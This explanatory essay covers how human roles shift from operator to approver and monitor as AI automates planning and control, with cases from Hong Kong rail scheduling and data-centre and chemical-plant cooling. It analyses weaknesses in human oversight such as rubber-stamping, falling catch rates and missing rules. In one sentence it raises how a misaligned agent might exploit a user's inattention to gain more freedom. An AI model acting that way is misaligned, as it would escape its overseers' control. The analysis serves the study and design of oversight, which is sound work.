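# How the Human Role Changes as AI Takes Over Planning and Control

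## From operator to approver: the roles people hold in automated work

In many organisations, software now draws up work schedules, allocates staff, adjusts industrial equipment and inspects finished goods, all of which people used to do. People usually stay in the process, but they now approve what the software proposes, monitor it as it runs, set its limits or evaluate its past performance. A hybrid system is a planning or control system in which people and AI each make some of the decisions. The division of decisions varies between systems and often changes within a single system over the years. Specialists in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have been trying to describe this division since the mid-twentieth century.

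Suppose a bus depot services part of its fleet every night. A planner reads the drivers' defect reports, decides which buses go into the workshop, assigns them to mechanics and bays, and calls everyone involved. She is an operator, a person who decides each step and either carries it out or directs others to. The depot then buys a scheduling program, which at first only prints a suggested list. The planner uses what she likes from the list and makes the arrangements herself. This is recommendation mode, in which the AI advises and a person carries out the advice. She is still an operator, because no bus goes into the workshop unless she sends it.

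Her role changes when the depot connects the program to the workshop's job system. Every evening the program proposes a complete schedule, she reads it and presses a button to approve it, and the program then sends the jobs out. She is now an approver, a person who must consent before a machine's proposal takes effect. This arrangement is called management by consent.

A year later the depot lets the program release the schedule at six o'clock unless the planner stops it. This is management by exception, in which the machine acts unless a person objects. The planner is now a monitor, a person who watches a machine that acts without prior approval, and who can step in. The program has direct control, since its decisions take effect without a person carrying them out. If she strikes a bus off the list, that is an override, a person's replacement or cancellation of a machine's decision. The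 switch from consent to exception changes what happens when she does nothing, even if the schedules themselves are identical. If she is off sick or busy one evening, the buses now go to the workshop on a schedule nobody has read, whereas under management by consent they would have stayed in the yard.

Somebody also had to set the rules that no mechanic works more than ten hours and that no bus with a brake defect goes back on the road unrepaired. That person is a limit-setter, who decides in advance what the machine may do and may never look at an individual schedule. Every few months, an engineer reviews the record of breakdowns and missed defects and decides whether the depot should keep using the program, or let it plan tyre changes as well. This engineer is a safety reviewer, who judges from evidence whether a system may start, continue or have more freedom. If the review goes badly,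 the depot returns to its fallback, the way of working that remains when the AI fails or someone switches it off. For this depot, the fallback is the defect reports and the telephone, which work only if somebody can still plan a night's work without the program. One person can hold several of these roles, and in a small depot probably would.

### Supervisory control and the ten levels

Engineers called the planner's new position supervisory control long before scheduling programs reached bus depots. In the 1970s they wanted machines to work on the seabed, at depths where human divers were reaching their limits. Remotely operated arms were clumsy, and no robot could do the work unaided. Their compromise was to have a machine with sensors, motors and a computer decide and act by itself for short periods under restricted conditions, while a person monitored it and occasionally took the controls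 or reprogrammed it.

With an experimental arm at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the operator's job became teaching, starting, watching and interrupting the machine. To program the arm to take a nut off a bolt, the operator placed the gripper on the nut and recorded the position, set the strength of the grip, recorded a half turn, and added a short outward pull with a test attached. If the pull met more than a set resistance, the nut was still on the thread, and the arm went back, let go and turned again. If it met less, the nut was free. The operator could then run the routine on any nut, whichever way it faced, and could take back control at any moment by pulling the control stick or pressing a stop button.

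Most later writers start from a scale that came out of the same research. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) set out ten levels, from manual work to full automation. At the time, people tended to think of a system as either automated or not. The original table ran to three pages, and later authors usually print a condensed version, roughly as follows.

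| Level | What the computer does | What is left to the person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | Decides and acts |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options | Chooses and acts |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Chooses and acts |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Follows it or does something else |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Consents or refuses |
| 6 | Carries out its suggestion after a limited time | May veto before the time runs out |
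| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Learns of it afterwards |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person on request | Must ask |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person if its program so determines | May never hear of it |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person | Nothing |

At level 5, management by consent, the machine acts only if a person approves. At level 6, which is management by exception in the strict sense, it acts unless a person vetoes the decision. From level 7 upwards it only informs people of its decisions, and near the top it may not do even that. A monitor at level 7 learns of a decision after it has taken effect, when it may be too late to reverse. She can call back a bus from the workshop queue, but she can do little about one that left the depot an hour ago with worn brakes.

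Critics have correctly complained that the scale gives designers no guidance on which level to choose, but Sheridan and Verplank intended only to describe the options. Researchers still use the scale. In *An Autonomy-Aware Metamodel for Human-AI Collaboration in Software Engineering*, Hasan, Kulonen and colleagues (2026) aligned five new levels with it. They define those levels by four kinds of authority: to carry out a task, to break it into smaller tasks, to start a task without an outside prompt, and to change the collaboration itself, including who takes part and which rules apply. A "delegated executor" has only the first, a "proactive actor" has the first three, and an "autonomous orchestrator" has all four.

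This distinguishes programs that the older scale groups together. One depot program might only reorder tonight's jobs, while another could also open new jobs or take the night supervisor out of the approval chain. If each waits ten minutes for a veto, both are at level 6, though few depots would regard them as equally safe. But Hasan and colleagues' delegated executor category spans levels 5 and 6, so it includes both programs that need a planner's approval to act and programs that act unless the planner vetoes in time. That difference matters a lot to the planner. Their proposal is conceptual, and they illustrate it by analysing a single tool for drawing up software requirements.

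### Four functions, each with its own level

A single number also doesn't show which part of the work the machine does. In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens, in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation*, split automation into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. Each function can have a high or low level of automation, independently of the others. They separated the functions because the ten levels mostly describe who chooses and who acts, and leave out the systems that gather and analyse the information behind the choice.

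Two more hypothetical depots divide the work differently. In the first, sensors on each bus report brake wear to a program, which estimates how many days each brake has left. A planner then writes the schedule and assigns the jobs. Gathering and analysis are almost fully automatic, while deciding and acting are manual. In the second, mechanics measure the brakes with a gauge and type in the figures, and the program works out the priorities, picks the buses and books the bays. Only the gathering is manual. On the ten-level scale, the planner at the first depot appears firmly in charge because she makes every decision, but she has never seen the brakes. If the program's estimate is wrong, her decision will be wrong too, and she has no second source to check it against. At the second depot, the program chooses the buses, but the mechanics know the brakes' condition from their own measurements,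 and one of them may well notice if the program leaves out a bus with bad brakes.

An approver who sees only the program's summary of a case is checking the decision against information the program selected, so her approval, though formally complete, may add very little.

### User roles for AI agents

The older scales were developed for vehicles, aircraft and industrial plants. AI agents, which are AI models that use tools to carry out tasks over many steps, do office work, and their users often interact with them through conversation. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) therefore defines five levels by the user's role. It keeps the model, its tools and the request (for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022) the same at every level and varies only that role.

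An *operator* plans and does the research, while the agent suggests search terms, summarises a report on request or completes a line of code. A *collaborator* shares the work with the agent. The agent drafts a plan, and the user edits it and keeps some tasks, perhaps the data analysis. The user can also take over any of the agent's tasks at any time. A *consultant* gives direction while the agent plans and executes. The user can pause the agent and ask for changes, but may be unable to edit its output directly or take over. The agent contacts an *approver* only when it meets an obstacle it cannot clear alone, such as a missing password, or needs approval for a consequential action. It shows its plan but does not invite comment. An *observer* can only read the activity logs and press an emergency off-switch.

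The terms "approver" and "observer" do not match the roles at the bus depot. The depot planner approves every schedule, but Feng and colleagues place an agent that needs the user's approval for every suggestion at the lowest level, with the user as operator. Their approver signs off only some actions, and they note that the agent may find it difficult to recognise reliably which ones need approval. Their observer has less power than a monitor, who can correct one decision without shutting everything down. Below, "approver" and "monitor" keep the wider meanings they had at the depot.

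Feng and colleagues mainly argue that autonomy is a design decision, separable from capability. They define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement. A very capable agent can stop for consent before each step, as some coding agents do before running a command, while an agent that can use only a calculator can run all day unattended. This seems right as far as it goes, and it means that an organisation that moves its staff from approving to monitoring has chosen to do so and cannot attribute the change to the technology alone. Feng and colleagues allow that capability and environment influence autonomy. They also say that more human involvement can make the result worse, for instance when the material is so complex that the user cannot follow it and introduces errors the agent would have avoided.

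Feng and colleagues observe that an agent that earns money unaided and one that needs a single click of approval from a user carry similar risks. Yet some safety frameworks treat the ability to earn money unaided as a warning sign, and would count the first agent as more dangerous. A developer can design the approval step, but whether it stops anything depends on the person giving approval and on what that person has time to see.

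### What the scales leave out

The most obvious thing the scale leaves out is how many decisions a person has to approve. A planner who approves one schedule each evening and a planner who approves four hundred separate job changes both work at level 5. The scale also leaves out how long the person has to object. Level 6 gives the person a limited time to veto, whether that is ten seconds or ten hours. Finally, the scale doesn't account for whether the person can tell a good proposal from a bad one.

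In *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, Olson and Sarter (2001) asked 30 airline pilots of the Boeing 757 to fly eight descents while responding to instructions from air traffic control. Each descent contained a conflict, either because the instruction combined incompatible goals or because the automated flight systems were about to carry it out inappropriately. The pilots could refuse the automation's proposed action, but they often did not detect the conflict, especially under time pressure, and so let the action go ahead. They did particularly badly when the fault lay in how the automation would carry out the instruction, which is the kind of fault a consent step exists to catch. These trained professionals missed conflicts even though every descent contained one. On an ordinary working day, when nearly all proposals are sound, an approver has less reason to be on the lookout,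 and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, is more likely.

The questions Feng and colleagues leave open include how to keep approvers from rubber-stamping and how a misaligned agent, meaning one whose objective runs contrary to its user's, might exploit a user's inattention to gain more freedom. They also propose a test of autonomy called assisted evaluation. An evaluator first runs the agent on a task with no help, then adds human involvement round by round, beginning with simple approvals, until the agent reaches a set standard of success. The least involvement that suffices determines the agent's level of autonomy. The test measures how much help an agent needs to finish its work. It doesn't measure what share of bad actions the helper would stop, and an agent could need no help at all while proposing things that a careful person ought to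 refuse.

Newer risk frameworks fill some of the gaps. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) adopts the five user roles and adds a rubric of twelve dimensions, each scored from 1 to 3, including reversibility, the scale of possible harm, and decision scope, which runs from a single task to the whole enterprise. A score of 3 on any dimension puts the agent in the highest risk tier, whatever its other scores. An agent whose user directs every step is therefore still in the top tier if its actions are irreversible, which the older scales could not show. But the autonomy dimension gives the lowest risk score to any system that requires a human in the loop for every action, whether or not that person is attentive. None of the twelve dimensions measures how many actions the person must judge in a day or how often the judgement is right.

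### Counting the errors that get through

A short piece of arithmetic puts the missing quantities together. Let *n* be the number of decisions a machine makes in a day, *h* the share of them that are harmful, and *c* the catch rate, meaning the share of harmful decisions that a check stops. The machine then makes *n* × *h* harmful decisions a day, the check stops a share *c* of them, and the number that get through is

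*n* × *h* × (1 − *c*).

The figures below are illustrative and do not describe any real system. The number of staff is the same in each row.

| Case | Decisions a day | Harmful share | Catch rate | Harmful decisions a day | Get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 200 | 1% | 80% | 2 | 0.4 |
| Ten times the volume | 2,000 | 1% | 40% | 20 | 12 |
| Same volume, better machine | 2,000 | 0.1% | 40% | 2 | 1.2 |

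At the starting point, one harmful decision gets through every two and a half days. Ten times the volume would alone raise that to 4 a day. The figure is 12 because the catch rate has also halved, which raises the share of harmful decisions that get through from 20% to 60%. In the last row, the machine errs a tenth as often, which exactly cancels the growth in volume, but three times as many harmful decisions still get through as at the start, entirely because the check is weaker.

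A fall in the catch rate is plausible because more decisions leave less time to check each one. A single planner checking for eight hours a day has 2 minutes and 24 seconds for each of 200 decisions, but only about 14 seconds for each of 2,000. To bring the middle row back down to 0.4 a day, she would have to catch 98% of the harmful decisions at that speed.

A shortage of time has different effects under management by consent and management by exception. Suppose the planner refuses to hurry and properly examines only 200 of the day's 2,000 decisions. Under consent, the other 1,800 wait and somebody complains about the backlog, whereas under exception they take effect unexamined. If she picks her 200 at random and recognises 80% of the harmful ones among them, she catches only 8% of the day's harmful decisions. If 1% of all decisions are harmful, more than 18 of the 20 harmful ones get through.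 She would catch more if the program directed her to the doubtful cases, provided that it identified them correctly.

The catch rate can fall even when neither the staff nor the workload changes. It is an average over different kinds of error, and people find some kinds much harder to see, as Olson and Sarter's pilots did. In the earlier example, 2 of the 200 decisions made each day were harmful. If four fifths of the harmful decisions are obvious and one fifth subtle, staff who catch 95% of the obvious ones and 20% of the subtle ones catch 80% overall, and 0.4 a day get through. If the supplier then improves the program until it makes no obvious errors, it makes only 0.4 harmful decisions a day. Those are all subtle, so the catch rate drops to 20% and 0.32 a day still get through. An organisation that looked only at the program's error rate would report a fivefold improvement, but the number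 of harmful decisions getting through would have fallen by only a fifth, which the people affected would hardly notice.

The formula treats all harmful decisions as equally bad, so an organisation with a few catastrophic risks among many trivial ones would have to count them separately. It also ignores the good decisions that a check stops by mistake, so a planner who rejected every schedule would have a perfect catch rate even though no buses would run. The organisation can count *n* from its logs, but *h* and *c* are harder to estimate because a harmful decision that nobody catches may leave no sign until a bus breaks down, and perhaps not even then. To estimate them, the organisation has to trace failures back to the decisions behind them, have a second person re-examine a sample of what the approver passed, or plant known errors among the proposals and count how many the approver finds.

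## Railway maintenance in Hong Kong: planners who built the schedule now approve it

The MTR Corporation runs Hong Kong's railways and can work on the tracks only at night, when no passenger trains run. Every week more than 10,000 people carry out over 2,600 engineering works, such as grinding rails smooth, replacing track and checking for damage. Chun and Suen (2014), in *Engineering Works Scheduling for Hong Kong's Rail Network*, put the nightly window at roughly four to five hours. It has not grown since. MTR's *Tuen Mun South Extension Project* (2026), a notice about night work at one station, gives it as around 1am to 5am.

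The jobs conflict with one another. More than 200 of them each week need "possession", or exclusive use, of a stretch of track. Some need the power on so that engineering trains can run, while others need it off for the workers' safety. They also compete for locomotives, wagons and train operators, and on open sections of line the total noise from jobs in an area must stay within a limit.

### The weekly meeting

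Until 2004, planners from several departments scheduled engineering works face to face in a weekly Engineering Works Meeting. Andy Chun, a computer scientist at the City University of Hong Kong, led the team that built the AI engine that changed this process. *Scheduling Engineering Works for the MTR Corporation in Hong Kong*, by Chun, Yeung and colleagues, describes the old routine. Departments submitted requests through a web-based system, the Engineering Works and Traffic Information Management System (ETMS), which printed them as a list. The planners went through the list one job at a time, granting the most urgent first, while keeping some 60 to 70 rules in mind. There was never room for every job, so when one didn't fit, they tried to combine it with an approved job nearby so that the two could share a locomotive, an operator or a supervisor. Afterwards somebody typed the decisions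 back into the computer. The plan was ready three weeks before the work, but changes kept arriving until the night the work was done.

These planners were operators. Several senior managers had been spending several hours a week designing a plan, according to *Application of Artificial Intelligence for a Computerized Maintenance Scheduling System*, by Daniel Lai, then MTR's chief information officer, and Chun. From October 2004 the engine drew up the week's plan in a few minutes, and the managers received it a day before their meeting so that they could settle minor conflicts in advance. Lai and Chun wrote that the meeting now served mainly to review and approve the plan. By 2014, according to Chun and Suen, it served purely to vet the engine's schedule.

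This is management by consent, because the planners approve the schedule. They also still handle disputes over scarce resources, which departments have to negotiate between themselves. The engineers on the track kept control of how they do the work. In a 2014 Slashdot interview, *Dr. Andy Chun Answers Your Questions About Artificial Intelligence*, Chun said that they have "total say on how best to get their job done". The engine decides which jobs matter most on a given day and whether there are enough people and equipment to do them.

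Everyone who wrote these accounts either built the system or worked for the company that bought it. Ted Suen, Chun's co-author in 2014, was by then MTR's chief information officer. They knew the system better than outsiders could, but they also had good reason to present it as a success, so Chun's remark that everyone he had talked to loved it calls for some caution.

### Before, during and after the meeting

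Before the engine writes the weekly plan, it checks each job request on submission against the rules, the available resources and the jobs already in the system. Feedback used to take up to a week and now takes seconds. If the engine warns of a problem, the requester can move the job to another night, negotiate with whoever has the conflicting booking, or give up. Some requests therefore change or disappear before any planner sees them, and if the warning was mistaken, the people at the meeting have no particular reason to find out.

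After the meeting approves the weekly schedule, the engine handles changes to it, such as emergency repairs and cancellations. It first tries to fit in a new job without disturbing the others, and if it can't, it tries combining jobs. In the first version, the engine proposed these changes and a planner approved them. Chun and Suen describe changes in the redesigned system as "automatically resolved" and do not say who approves them, so it is unclear whether human approval still covers these changes as fully as it covers the weekly schedule.

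### How the engine builds a schedule

The engine treats the week's schedule as a constraint satisfaction problem, which consists of variables, a list of values that each variable may take (its domain), and constraints on which values can go together. A solution gives every variable a value from its domain and satisfies all the constraints. At MTR, each request has at least two yes-or-no variables: whether to grant it and whether to combine it with another. A request for two nights out of five, for example, has further variables for the choice of nights.

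Hard rules are constraints that the engine may never break. In the first engine, for example, a possession needed 200 metres of protected track around it if the power was on and 100 metres if it was off, and people working on foot had to stay at least 600 metres from a powered possession. Soft rules are preferences that the engine can break if necessary.

Even if the engine only had to grant or refuse each of 2,600 requests, there would be 2^2600 possible answers, a 783-digit number and far too many for any computer to try. The engine therefore takes the requests in order of priority, and earlier ones first, as the human planners did. In the first pass, it grants as many as it can, then combines some of those to save resources. In the second, it uses the saved resources to fit in requests that failed the first time.

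A made-up example with one section of track and two nights, Monday and Tuesday, shows why the second pass helps. Job A clears the drains and job B replaces rail clips, both with the power off. Job C tests an electric engineering train, which needs the power on. Each job takes one night, and A has the highest priority and C the lowest. Two hard rules apply. Jobs can share the section on the same night only if the engine combines them, and the engine can combine a power-on job only with other power-on jobs. The second rule was a real one in MTR's first engine.

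| Step | Monday | Tuesday | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pass: grant jobs in order | A | B | C |
| First pass: combine jobs | A and B | Free | C |
| Second pass: try again | A and B | C | None |

Each job can go on Monday, go on Tuesday or be left out, so there are 27 possible schedules. Only two include all three jobs without breaking a rule: the one in the table and the same schedule with the nights swapped. A person can work this out on paper. Planning 200 possessions under several hundred instances of rules is much harder, which helps explain why the meetings took hours and planners made mistakes.

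The planners also had to be able to understand the schedules the engine produced. Chun and colleagues at first used a genetic algorithm, which combines candidate schedules and keeps those that score best on a formula for overall quality. It produced good schedules, but the planners found it hard and slow to work out what a difference in score meant. Chun and colleagues then switched to the planners' own method for the high-priority jobs and kept the genetic algorithm for the rest. They also made the engine explain each refusal by listing the rules the job would have broken or the resources that were missing. An approver probably needs these explanations more than an operator does, because she did not make the choices herself. But they cover only the jobs the engine refused, so they don't help her with a job that it granted and should have refused.

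### The handover and the claimed gains

MTR introduced the first engine in steps. The engine began checking new requests in June 2004, scheduling the week in October, and handling quarterly plans in November. Planners therefore saw it apply their rules for several months before it proposed a whole schedule.

The redesign was a bigger change. In 2007 MTR had merged with the operator of the commuter lines, where the power normally stays on at night and the power zones do not match the stretches of track that jobs occupy. MTR introduced a new version of ETMS in November 2012 without the AI engine. The developers then tested the engine on operating data from the new system, started a parallel run in May 2013 and put the engine fully into service on all lines in July 2013.

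Chun and Suen claim that automatic scheduling saves several person-days of planning a week and that ETMS saves more than 30 minutes every night. The half hour matters a lot in a four-hour window, but it comes from the wider software, which speeds up dispatching in the control centre so that crews can start sooner. MTR might have had most of that benefit with people still writing the schedule. METRO Magazine's *Hong Kong rail uses artificial intelligence to deploy engineers* (2014) valued the extra half hour at $800,000 a year. Chun and Suen put the productivity gain from the whole system at over US$1 million a year but do not show how they reached the figure.

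They also credit the AI with contributing to MTR's 99.9% on-time rate. This is weak evidence of an effect, because the rate had almost no room to improve and the network has grown a lot since 2004, when the first engine arrived. That year, MTR already scored 99.7% for punctuality and 99.9% for train delivery. Hong Kong's Electrical and Mechanical Services Department reports 99.9% on both measures for 2025, along with 83 delays of eight minutes or more from causes within MTR's control.

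### Errors in the rules

Chun and Suen's boldest claim is that the engine improves safety by eliminating any chance that a person will overlook something, because it checks every rule every time.

Before the first engine went live, Chun and colleagues compared its schedules with 21 weeks of schedules that people had made. The human schedules broke an average of 5 to 10 hard rules a day. Some of these violations were typing errors, and others were real mistakes that staff corrected before the work took place. The engine's schedules broke none, which was almost certain because it built them to satisfy the same rules that the developers used to judge them. The engine did prevent regular errors at the start of the process, but later checks had already been catching them, and the comparison does not show that the tracks became safer.

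A schedule can satisfy every rule in the engine and still be dangerous if a rule is missing. If nobody had written down the rule about power in the example above, the engine could put all three jobs on Monday night and report no violations, even though people would be clearing drains on a section where the power was on. The schedule would even look like an improvement, since it leaves Tuesday free.

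When the developers tested the redesigned engine on real operating data, they found what Chun and Suen call "gaps" in its knowledge, which they filled before launch. The first project had a similar difficulty. Most of MTR's rules were already in writing, but the team also had to deal with undocumented knowledge and with "grey areas" that the experts needed to clarify. Chun said in the Slashdot interview that people fill in gaps from experience, whereas computers "need everything spelled out". The developers wrote test cases for every rule in the first engine. Such tests show whether the engine applies a rule correctly, but they can't reveal a missing rule.

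Some of the errors therefore now come from the rule-writer, who is a limit-setter, rather than the planner. A rule-writer who leaves out a rule spoils every schedule in which the situation arises until somebody notices, whereas a tired planner who forgets one spoils a single night's schedule and may remember it the following week. Extensive testing on real data is the right response, and MTR's testing lasted months. Chun and Suen report that the engine needed no maintenance after July 2013, but they were writing less than a year later, and a rare gap in the rules might not have come up yet.

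That leaves the weekly meeting as a check on the rules. A three-hour meeting would allow about four seconds for each of the 2,600 jobs, or about 54 seconds each if it covered only the 200 or so that take possession of track. Experienced planners might spot a dangerous combination at that speed, particularly those who used to build the schedules by hand, but their successors will have had less practice. Chun and Suen list "knowledge retention" among the engine's benefits, since the job takes years to learn and the engine preserves what the experts knew. But people at the meeting can catch a missing rule only if at least one of them knows it independently of the engine. Neither Chun and Suen nor Lai and Chun report how often planners change the proposed schedule at the meeting, which would be the simplest sign of whether they still check it.

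### The 2022 incidents and the system today

Two serious incidents disrupted MTR's train services in November and December 2022, and the company appointed a panel of experts to review how it maintains the railway. In one incident, a metal barrier beside the track failed at Yau Ma Tei station, which investigators attributed largely to problems with the equipment register. In the other, a part inside a train coupler failed on the Tseung Kwan O line, which they attributed largely to problems with a supplier's quality. The panel's report (MTR, 2023) does not mention ETMS or its AI engine, and nothing in it suggests that scheduling played a part.

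There are limits to what a better schedule can achieve. The engine works on the jobs that people submit, so if a piece of equipment is missing from the register and nobody has asked to inspect it, the schedule would leave it out and the people at the meeting would not notice. The panel also found that useful working time can shrink to around two hours a night, and it expected demand for track time to exceed supply on several lines in some future periods. An optimiser can fit more jobs into the night but can't lengthen it, and MTR planned to gain time in other ways, including remotely operated warning lights and, where necessary, ending train services early or starting them late.

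Under a procedure named "release of concession", a maintenance department can also approve its own requests to postpone scheduled work if it takes measures to keep the equipment safe. The panel saw no evidence that these postponements had caused the incidents, but it wanted more checks on them, and MTR agreed to have an independent quality team examine the process. The Hong Kong government's *East Rail Line Engineering Train Incidents* (2025) reports two later incidents, in February and April 2025, in which equipment on engineering trains malfunctioned after maintenance work.

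The engine's current status is uncertain. City University of Hong Kong's *MTR*, an undated project page, says the redesigned version has been in daily use since July 2013. MTR has since taken an interest in other kinds of AI. According to The Standard's *Guangzhou tech firm brings AI rail solutions to MTR*, a Chinese supplier whose system predicts train faults has been expanding its work with the company.

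### Planners elsewhere

Researchers have paid little attention to how such systems affect planners' work. In *Marrying math and mind*, Azani, Tan and colleagues (2025) found 59,404 publications on production planning in factories, of which 856 discussed the human side. After screening and following up citations, they had 24 papers. The researchers favour leaving the final decision to the planner because planning systems are rigid. If a supplier fails to deliver, the system may not have that information in time, whereas a planner can hear about it and negotiate.

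In one factory case, the approver has good reason to distrust the software. *Comparative Analysis of Human and Artificial Intelligence Planning in Production Processes* (2024) describes a press shop that stamps parts for electric motors, where a single planner schedules all the work. The software proposes the best plan it can find and the planner confirms it, which halves his workload. An added AI function forecasts how long each production order will take, but the planner reported no significant time saving from it.

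The researchers compared these forecasts with the actual times for 18 products. The AI's forecasts came within 25% of the actual time less often than the standard times in the company's records did, and some of its errors were enormous. Its forecasts tended to improve as the shop repeated an order, but for a third of the products they got no better or got worse. One likely reason is that workers recorded stoppages inconsistently, so the AI was learning from poor data. The researchers assume the planner ignored the absurd forecasts and used the standard times. If so, he could do this because he had the standard times to compare with the forecasts. The study did not measure whether overriding the plan improved production.

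MTR's engine and the press shop's software each give the planner one plan to accept or reject. Generative AI, which produces new text, forecasts and scenarios, can give a planner far more to judge. *Augmentation or overwhelm?* (Shurrab and Jonsson, 2026), a study from Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden and Ajman University, covers supply chain planners, who forecast demand and decide what to make, buy and stock. Shurrab and Jonsson compared job specifications from four companies that had adopted generative AI or were building it (Amazon, Tesla, Colgate-Palmolive and The Warehouse Group) with job specifications from eight companies that had not. They classified the companies using other evidence, such as executives' statements and technical papers, to avoid circular reasoning. They also interviewed four senior managers, three of them at adopters.

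In the specifications, companies without generative AI wanted "process guardians", who follow procedures accurately and deal with exceptions, while the adopters wanted "supply chain architects", who design the planning process and can tolerate ambiguity. The Amazon manager said that planners now make million-dollar stock decisions that used to need senior approval, and that an analysis that used to take six to eight hours now takes five minutes. A planner might once have compared three scenarios for a big event, but the AI can generate three hundred. Planners therefore gain authority just as it becomes harder to see what they should do with it, which Shurrab and Jonsson call the autonomy–ambiguity paradox.

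A planner who has one afternoon to choose among three hundred scenarios might not feel in control, even though a machine that offers many options and leaves the choice to a person ranks low on Sheridan and Verplank's scale of automation, at level 2. Amazon handles this by screening the scenarios automatically and sending people only those that deviate beyond a threshold. This makes the work manageable, but the screening then determines what people examine, and they would miss a bad scenario that looks ordinary.

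Shurrab and Jonsson arrange their findings into five stages, with a characteristic tension at each step up.

| Stage | Planner's role | Tension in moving to the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Process guardian: carries out plans made elsewhere | Automation takes away the tasks that planners regard as their job |
| 2 | Hybrid executor: also makes small improvements | Planners answer for advice they have no authority to enforce |
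| 3 | Analytical partner: challenges assumptions and advises other departments | The AI produces more scenarios than anyone can assess |
| 4 | Supply chain architect: owns the planning process | Oversight slows down the quick responses that justified the AI |
| 5 | AI orchestrator: manages AI agents and designs the system | |

Shurrab and Jonsson recommend a remedy for each tension. Companies should decide which old tasks to automate first, state who has the right to decide, filter the scenarios, and write down when a person may override the AI. The researchers expect planners to become overloaded and leave if companies add the work of checking the AI without removing any of the old work.

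That last prediction comes from theory, as they acknowledge, and none of their companies had followed the path to overload. The evidence for the stages is also thinner than the table suggests. The companies without generative AI clustered at stages 1 and 2 and the adopters at 4 and 5, so the study infers the route between them by comparing different companies. Amazon and Tesla may have wanted a different sort of planner before they had any generative AI, although Shurrab and Jonsson note that Amazon added AI literacy to its requirements only after it introduced its new forecasting model in 2023. Job specifications also lag behind practice. The adopters' advertisements still stressed Excel and never mentioned some of the AI tools that came up in the interviews. All four interviewees were managers, and planners who have to choose among the three hundred scenarios might describe the change differently.

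## Data-centre cooling and a chemical plant: from AI advice to direct control

MTR's planners approve one schedule a week, but people who run a cooling plant or a distillation column may have to adjust it every few minutes, day and night, so even quick checks of each proposal take up much of their time. At Google's data centres and a Japanese plant that makes materials for synthetic rubber, operators at first carried out an AI's advice by hand. Both operations then gave the AI direct control, and the operators began monitoring it instead.

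Servers turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, and a data centre removes it with pumps, cooling towers and chillers, which are large refrigeration machines. At Google, conventional software already ran this equipment by fixed rules, and operators adjusted the rules and settings as conditions changed. The difficulty was the number of possible combinations of settings. Jim Gao, an engineer who helped design Google's cooling systems and later led the AI work, gives a simplified example in the Sequoia Capital podcast interview *Phaidra's Jim Gao on Building the Fourth Industrial Revolution with Reinforcement Learning*. Ten machines with ten settings each can run in ten billion combinations, and a real data centre has far more machines and settings.

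A distillation column at ENEOS Materials' plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, separates butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, from substances that boil at almost the same temperature. Operators had to keep the column's liquid level steady, keep the product pure, and use as much waste heat as possible to reduce the steam the column needed. Standard controllers correct a valve according to the gap between a reading and its target. They could not balance these aims when the weather changed, and neither could more advanced controllers that use a mathematical model of the process. Operators therefore adjusted two valves by hand about every 15 minutes, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*.

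### Advice that operators carried out by hand

For Google's first system, the company and its AI laboratory DeepMind trained neural networks on past readings from thousands of sensors. *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) explains that one group of networks predicted the site's power usage effectiveness (PUE), the building's total energy use divided by the energy its computing equipment uses. Two more groups predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, to keep the recommendations within operating limits. Google's staff then reviewed the recommendations and made the changes themselves.

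Gao remembers sitting with plant operators at a data centre in Iowa, reading the AI's recommendations and concluding that it had learned the wrong thing. They tried the recommendations anyway, and energy use fell sharply. The operators could be sceptical at this stage because no recommendation took effect until they acted on it, and they could watch the effect of each change.

The routine was tedious, though. Gao says operators were checking their email about every 15 minutes for new advice, and they had better things to do. In *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, Gamble and Gao (2018) report that the operators had learned some useful practices from the system, such as spreading the cooling load over more machines, but found that its advice took too much effort and supervision to carry out. The operators asked whether Google could get similar savings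 without the manual work.

Google went straight from recommendation mode to direct control. It could instead have given operators a button to approve each set of changes, so that they no longer had to type them in. Gamble and Gao do not discuss that option. It would have saved some effort, but operators would still have had to read and judge every proposal, and the new system produces one every five minutes, or 288 a day.

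ENEOS Materials and its control-systems supplier, Yokogawa, planned the advice phase as one step in a longer test. They used a reinforcement learning algorithm that Yokogawa had developed with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a score for the results and changes its behaviour to score higher. The program has to make mistakes to learn this way, so the engineers first built a simulated copy of the column and trained the program there.

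According to Yokogawa (2022), engineers then reviewed the trained model. Using past operating data, they checked whether the model's control was stable and how it responded to problems. Using live data, they checked whether the product would stay within specification and whether veteran operators were satisfied with the model's instructions. If they found the model's behaviour hard to explain, or could not see a clear energy benefit, they sent it back for more training.

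For the next six months, operators reviewed the AI's recommendations and typed the ones they accepted into the plant's control system. Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials, said that this long period reduced the risk and helped operators understand and trust the model. Engineers could also have used it to compare the AI's judgment with the operators', by checking afterwards who was right each time an operator declined to enter a setting. Neither Control Global nor Yokogawa reports how often operators declined.

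### What happens every five minutes

Google's controller runs in the cloud. Every five minutes it reads the data centre's sensors, and its neural networks predict how different combinations of actions would affect energy use and temperature. It discards low-confidence actions and those that would break a safety limit. It then sends the remaining action with the lowest predicted energy use to the data centre, where the local control system checks it against its own limits and carries it out.

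Gamble and Gao do not say how the controller calculates its confidence, but a later paper, *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022), explains the calculation for a closely related controller. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues worked with the building-management firm Trane to adapt the Google method for two sites outside the company. Their controller has ten neural networks with the same design but different starting values. It treats the prediction for an action as reliable if the ten networks give similar results, and otherwise adds a safety margin equal to the standard deviation (spread) of their predictions.

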